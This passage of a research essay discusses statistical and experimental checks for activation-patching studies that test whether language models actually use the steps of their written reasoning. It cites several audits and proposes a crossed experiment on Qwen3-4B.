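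They then patched activations from one run into the other at the final question in the prompt and at filler tokens in the response, such as line breaks. They had chosen these positions with the help of a small network trained to reproduce the effect of the suggestion. Recovery is the share of the original divergence that the patch removes:

$$\text{Recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{after patch}}}{D_{\text{before patch}}}$$

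In Gemma-4-E4B-it, patching the filler tokens recovered 11.4% of the divergence, and patching both sets of positions recovered 16.2%. In DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, patching the question recovered 11.3%, and patching both sets recovered 19.3%. These recoveries were about 2 to 8 times as large as those from patching the same number of random positions, so the chosen positions carry some of the effect, but more than 80% of the divergence remained even when both sets were patched.

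The patches may have moved the predictions by even less than these percentages. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so if a patch moves the predictions a fraction $f$ of the way from one run to the other, the recovery is about $1 - (1 - f)^2$. A recovery of 19.3% would then mean that the patch moved the predictions only about 10% of the way. The rest of the suggestion's influence may be spread over many other positions, or it may have reached later tokens through layers below the patched one.

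Because the response is fixed, the experiment also can't measure how much these positions contribute to the model's final decision. When the models wrote their own responses, the suggestion lowered accuracy by 3.6 points in Gemma and 9.8 points in the DeepSeek model. If the patched positions accounted for a fifth of the larger drop, patching them would change accuracy by about 2 points, and a researcher would again need thousands of responses per arm to detect that change.

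## Deciding whether to trust a null or a positive result

Checking a patching result against every possible source of error can take far more work than the patch itself. But some checks take little work, and failing one can make the rest pointless. For example, if the model can't solve the problem, there is no reason to search its trace for copies of a step. The table lists the checks in roughly the order a researcher should run them.

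| Result | Check | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|
| Either | The model solves the task when it reasons | There is no successful reasoning to test |
| Null | A positive control has an effect | The method may be unable to detect anything |
| Null | The data exclude any effect large enough to matter | The experiment was too small |
| Null | Other layers and copies of the step show no effect either | The model may have used the step by another route |
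| Positive | A random or mismatched donor has less effect | Any disturbance might do the same |
| Positive | The answer changes to the predicted one | The patch may only have damaged the computation |
| Positive | The effect survives a second baseline | The replacement may have caused it |
| Positive | The effect holds on problems that played no part in choosing the layer or head | The choice may have picked out a lucky result |

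### Can the model do the task?

Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, compared two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They gave each model every problem twice, once after three worked examples and once by itself. They then copied a few sparse autoencoder features from the run with examples into the run without them, at layer 2 and the last token of the prompt, and measured the log-probability of the correct answer.

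In the 2.8B model, copying two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5, making it about 12 times as probable. In the 70M model, copying 20 features raised the log-probability about as often as it lowered it, sometimes by as much as 30 either way. Chen and colleagues describe this as no reliable effect, although the average fell by up to about 8 as they copied more features. They conclude that reasoning prompts produce causally useful features only in sufficiently large models.

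But both models fail almost all of these problems. Given five worked examples, Pythia-2.8B gets 1.06% of them right, according to Hugging Face's *Adding Evaluation Results*, an automatic update to the model's description page. Hugging Face gives 0.3% for Pythia-70M. On the test set of 1,319 problems (*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) gives the count), those scores amount to 14 and 4 correct answers. A larger model, with 160 million parameters, got only 3 right by Hugging Face's figures. The 70M score is for a retrained release and Chen and colleagues used the original, but EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, the developer's description of the model, reports no difference in benchmark performance between the two.

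Scores this close to zero create a floor effect, meaning the task is too hard to reveal differences between the models. Karki, Kamphuis and Frey (2025), in *EasyMath*, warn that a benchmark on which several models score zero is almost useless for comparing them. In their tests without worked examples, all six models scored 0.00 on GSM8K. But one of the six, Llama-3.2-3B, solved 35% of a set of harder competition problems, so its zero on GSM8K probably reflects how they extracted or scored the answers. A researcher who finds a zero should therefore read some of the outputs before concluding that the model can't do the task.

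The Pythia-70M result shows at most that these features don't help the model towards answers it almost never reaches. It doesn't show whether the model uses reasoning that it can carry out, such as a simple sum. The experiment also doesn't test a written reasoning step in either model, because the patch comes before the model writes anything.

The positive result for the 2.8B model has the same problem. If the correct answer had a probability of 1 in 10,000, a 12-fold increase would raise it to only about 1 in 800. The copied features might only have made the model more likely to give a number next, since the prompt with examples ends in "A:" and the other prompt contains just the problem.

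Chen and colleagues found that copying random features often raised the answer's log-probability more than copying the ones they had selected, and they infer that the useful information is spread over many features. But the method also replaces the whole activation with the autoencoder's reconstruction, which alone could change the answer's probability. If they drew the random features from the full dictionary, as they describe, most were probably zero in both runs, so copying them should have changed very little. Running the procedure without copying any features would show how much of the gain comes from the reconstruction.

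The preprint calls the contrast between the models a scale threshold. The published version by Chen and colleagues more cautiously limits the contrast to these two scales, but still treats size as the relevant difference. A fairer comparison would use two models that can both do the task. On the easier questions that Karki and colleagues wrote, Pythia-70M scored 8% and Pythia-1.4B 17%, while Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters scored 88% and 93%. The researcher could then keep only the problems that each model solves with a trace and fails without one.

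### What a null can exclude

A positive control should resemble the test as closely as possible, with the same layers, the same metric and problems of similar difficulty. If the control fails, the researcher has to repair the method before interpreting any null. If it succeeds, it shows only that the method can detect effects of about that size. To find out whether the method can detect weaker effects, the researcher can mix the donor activation with the original and reduce the donor's share until the control stops working.

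The controls also give a scale for the result. Suppose that patching a step flips the answer to the predicted one in 30% of trials, a random control does so in 11%, and a positive control in 83%. These numbers are illustrative, though the two control rates are close to those in the lookup audit. The step's share of the achievable effect is

$$\frac{30 - 11}{83 - 11} \approx 26\%$$

Dividing 30 by 83 would give 36%, which is too high because it includes flips that a random patch also produces. With 100 trials for each of the three rates, the 26% has a margin of error of about 14 points. It is also an average, so the 30% flip rate could come from 26% of the steps behaving like the positive control and the rest like the random control, or from a weak effect at every step.

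Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane's result is strong whichever ceiling is used, because the formula gives 91% with their positive control and 85% with text editing.

Even a result of no flips at all leaves room for a real effect. If the true flip rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no flips in 50 independent trials is $(1-p)^{50}$. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

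$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/50} \approx 5.8\%$$

Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, here 6%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 trials without a flip. The StrategyQA audit by Sathyanarayanan and colleagues appears to have used 20 questions per model. Even if Qwen3-4B scored zero on all 20, up to 14% of such questions could still show an effect. They acknowledge that the computation required to patch every layer limited their statistical power.

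This calculation requires independent trials, but several steps from the same trace are not independent. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report a margin of 2.8 points, which treats their 851 patches as independent even though they come from 224 problems, about four per problem. If results within a problem had a correlation of 0.5, the margin would be about 4.4 points. The wider margin hardly matters for a rate of 77%, but it could matter a great deal for a null result.

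A non-significant difference is not evidence of no difference, because a small enough experiment will rarely find anything significant. An **equivalence test** addresses this by starting with a margin $\delta$, the smallest effect that would matter. The researcher then checks whether the data exclude effects of that size in both directions. If $d$ is the measured difference between the step patch and the random control, and SE is its standard error, the result passes when

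$$-\delta < d - 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} \qquad \text{and} \qquad d + 1.645\,\mathrm{SE} < \delta$$

In other words, the 90% confidence interval has to fit between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each end is a separate test with a 5% error rate.

Suppose the step patch flips 13 of 100 answers and the random control flips 11 of 100. The difference is 2 points, with an interval from −5.6 to 9.6, which excludes an effect of 10 points but not one of 5. The researcher can use the positive control to choose a margin. If that control exceeds the random one by 72 points, she might decide that any effect below a tenth of this, or 7.2 points, is too small to matter. The interval extends past 7.2 points, so the result fails the test and is inconclusive. With about 320 trials in each arm, the test would have an 80% chance of passing if the true difference were zero. She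 has to fix the margin before she sees the results, because afterward she could always choose one wide enough for the result to pass.

A result that passes the checks still applies only to the layer and positions the researcher patched. For example, *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) patches activations from prompts that spell out a constraint into prompts that depend on it, though it doesn't test a written reasoning step. A probe, a small classifier trained on activations, determined which layer to patch. In Qwen3-14B, the patch raised the right answer's log-probability lead over a tempting shortcut from 1.40 to 7.78, compared with a change of only 0.84 for control prompts. In GPT-OSS-20B, the patch had no effect, even though the probe was 88% accurate at layer 20.

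*LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* interprets the null result as the model failing to use information it has. However, the layer where a probe decodes that information best may not be the layer where the model uses it, so earlier layers need testing too.

Dura and colleagues point out that patching a single token may miss the role of the whole segment of reasoning it belongs to. Before accepting a null, the researcher should widen the patch from the "6" to the full sentence, then to every statement of the product at once. Each wider patch disturbs the model more, so it needs a random control of the same width.

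### What a positive has to survive

The mismatched donor is the first control to run because it is the easiest. It should come from the same kind of position as the real donor and have a similar effect on the activation's length, so that the two differ mainly in content. In the pen problem, it could be an activation from another problem whose product is unrelated to Tom's pens. If it makes the model answer 13 as often as the real donor does, the effect doesn't depend on the donor's content.

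Getting the predicted answer is stronger evidence when more wrong answers were possible. On a yes/no question, every changed answer is the predicted one, so damage looks the same as a genuine effect. With ten equally likely wrong answers, damage would produce the predicted one only a tenth of the time. Damage alone can't explain the results of the lookup audit, where most patches at layer 8 gave the predicted name and at most 19% at any layer gave a different wrong answer.

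Patching from a second counterfactual donor is a stronger test than repeating the patch from the first. If the researcher patches in an "8" from a problem with 4 packs, the answer should change to 13, and if they patch in a "10" from a problem with 5 packs, it should change to 15. A patch that merely weakens 11, or happens to favour 13, would pass only one of these tests. The second donor also helps guard against hidden pathways, which distance-based detectors often miss, because the same pathway would have to produce two different answers. If replacing the activation with zeros has an effect but patching from either donor does not, the result shows only that the model depends on something at that position.

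Selection is harder to spot because a published result may not mention the layers or heads that didn't work. Suppose a patch works no better than the random control, and each flips 11% of answers on average at each of 36 layers. With 50 trials per layer, the measured rates will vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 4.4 points. If the layers varied independently, the best one would typically reach about 20%. A researcher who reported only that layer would seem to have found a patch that flips nearly twice as many answers as the control.

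To remove this bias, the researcher can pick the layer, head, steering strength and metric on one set of problems, then fix them and report the result on a second set. She should split the data by problem rather than by step, because steps from the same problem share numbers and wording. A slightly smaller effect on the second set is normal, but if the effect disappears, the original result probably came from a lucky choice of settings.

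Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane describe layer 8 as the most responsive layer in the middle of the network, and they do not mention using a separate set of problems to choose it. Any resulting selection bias is probably small. With 851 patches, the standard deviation of each rate is only about 1.4 points, or a little more allowing for several steps per problem, and layer 4 gave nearly the same result. Selection bias is a much greater danger when a study chooses among hundreds of heads using 32 problems.

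Choosing a layer with a measure that doesn't use the patching results also avoids the bias. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* does this with its probe, which makes its positive result for Qwen3-14B more convincing but weakens its null result for GPT-OSS-20B.

### How much each result should change the odds

Nulls and positives differ in how much they can tell us, because used steps often yield nulls but unused steps should rarely yield positives. Suppose 60% of used steps yield a null, because of copies, self-repair or a badly chosen layer, and 95% of unused steps do. Nobody has measured these rates for reasoning steps, so the inputs are purely illustrative. If a step is equally likely to be used or unused before the test, then after the test

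$$P(\text{unused} \mid \text{null}) = \frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.60} \approx 61\%$$

$$P(\text{used} \mid \text{positive}) = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.05} \approx 89\%$$

A null result raises the probability that a step is decorative from 50% to only 61%, which is weak evidence. If a better test gave a null for only 20% of used steps, a null would raise that probability to 83%.

Repeating the test helps less if every run can fail for the same reason. With three independent nulls at the original rates, the probability that the step is unused would rise to 80%. But if the model has a copy of the step in an earlier sentence, all three tests could miss that the step is used, and the second and third would add almost no evidence. Tests that can fail for different reasons, such as one that removes all copies and another that intervenes at an earlier layer, provide more evidence than repetitions.

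How far to trust a positive result depends heavily on how common used steps are. If only a tenth of the steps in a long trace are used, a step that tests positive has a 47% chance of being used at the rates above, because the unused steps produce more positives in total than the used ones. This matters when a researcher screens every sentence in a trace and reports the ones that stand out.

Choosing a layer after seeing the results can remove most of a positive result's remaining value as evidence. If each of 36 layers has an independent 5% chance of a false positive, an unused step has an 84% chance of a positive result in at least one of them. Even if every used step also gave a positive result, finding one would raise the probability that a step was used from 50% to only 54%. Neighbouring layers behave similarly, so the real chance of a false positive would be lower than 84%, but a positive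 result from an unreported sweep across layers still deserves much less confidence than one from a layer fixed in advance.

### A crossed experiment on Qwen3-4B

The two audits of Qwen3-4B differ in task, donor and success criterion, among other things. Testing both tasks with both donors, and scoring every run by both criteria, would separate the effects of these three differences.

Qwen3-4B should write its own traces for both tasks under the same settings, including thinking mode, which is easy to overlook. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which studies explanations that models give after answering, turns this mode off in Qwen3 models because it is on by default and adds an extended chain of thought. The researcher could leave it on or off, as long as she does the same throughout. She keeps only problems that the model solves with a trace, and she uses unpatched runs to fix this list before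 patching begins.

One question in the yes/no task might be whether a goldfish could live in the Dead Sea. The model might write "The Dead Sea is too salty for goldfish" and answer "No". The **counterfactual donor** comes from a prompt stating that the Dead Sea is now a freshwater lake, so its trace implies "Yes". For the lookup task, the donor comes from a problem with one changed fact, as in the original audit.

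The **empty donor** is a substitute for the run without reasoning. The researcher copies the trace, replaces the tested step with neutral filler that has the same number of tokens, and runs the model on the result. This removes the step's content but keeps the positions aligned. The filler is still a disturbance, so she also patches filler activations into an unimportant sentence of the same length.

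After each patch, the model writes the rest of the trace. At the answer line, she records the answer and the log-probabilities of the original and predicted answers. She can then score each run by flip-to-target and by the fall in log-probability relative to a control. The empty donor predicts no particular answer, so flip-to-target is undefined for it and she can count only whether the answer changes. On yes/no questions, she also needs a donor with a different reason for the same answer, such as "The Dead Sea is too acidic for goldfish", to estimate how often a patch flips the answer through damage alone.

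The table gives the effects to expect if one explanation accounts for the whole disagreement.

| Explanation | Yes/no, empty donor | Yes/no, counterfactual donor | Lookup, empty donor | Lookup, counterfactual donor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Small | Small | Large | Large |
| Donor | Small | Large | Small | Large |
| Procedure of the StrategyQA audit | Large | Large | Large | Large |

If the criterion is responsible, the two scores will disagree on the same runs. For instance, many answers might flip with the counterfactual donors while the CoT Mediation Index stays near zero. She should therefore publish the log-probability drops as well as the index.

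A large effect could also require both a lookup task and a counterfactual donor. The researcher can detect this by comparing the donor's effect across the two tasks. With 100 problems per condition and one step from each, the margin of error for this comparison is at most about 20 points, which is small enough to explain a gap as large as the one between 77% and zero. The experiment takes little compute on a 4-billion-parameter model.

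The experiment also needs a condition that repeats the original StrategyQA procedure with the original prompts, to check whether the zero reproduces. If it does, and all four new conditions show large effects, the researcher can change the new procedure back into the old one step by step. She could first use the dataset's notes instead of the model's own trace, then patch all the reasoning positions together, then hold the later text fixed, and finally use the shorter donor run with its misaligned positions. The change that makes the effect disappear would show where the zero came from.
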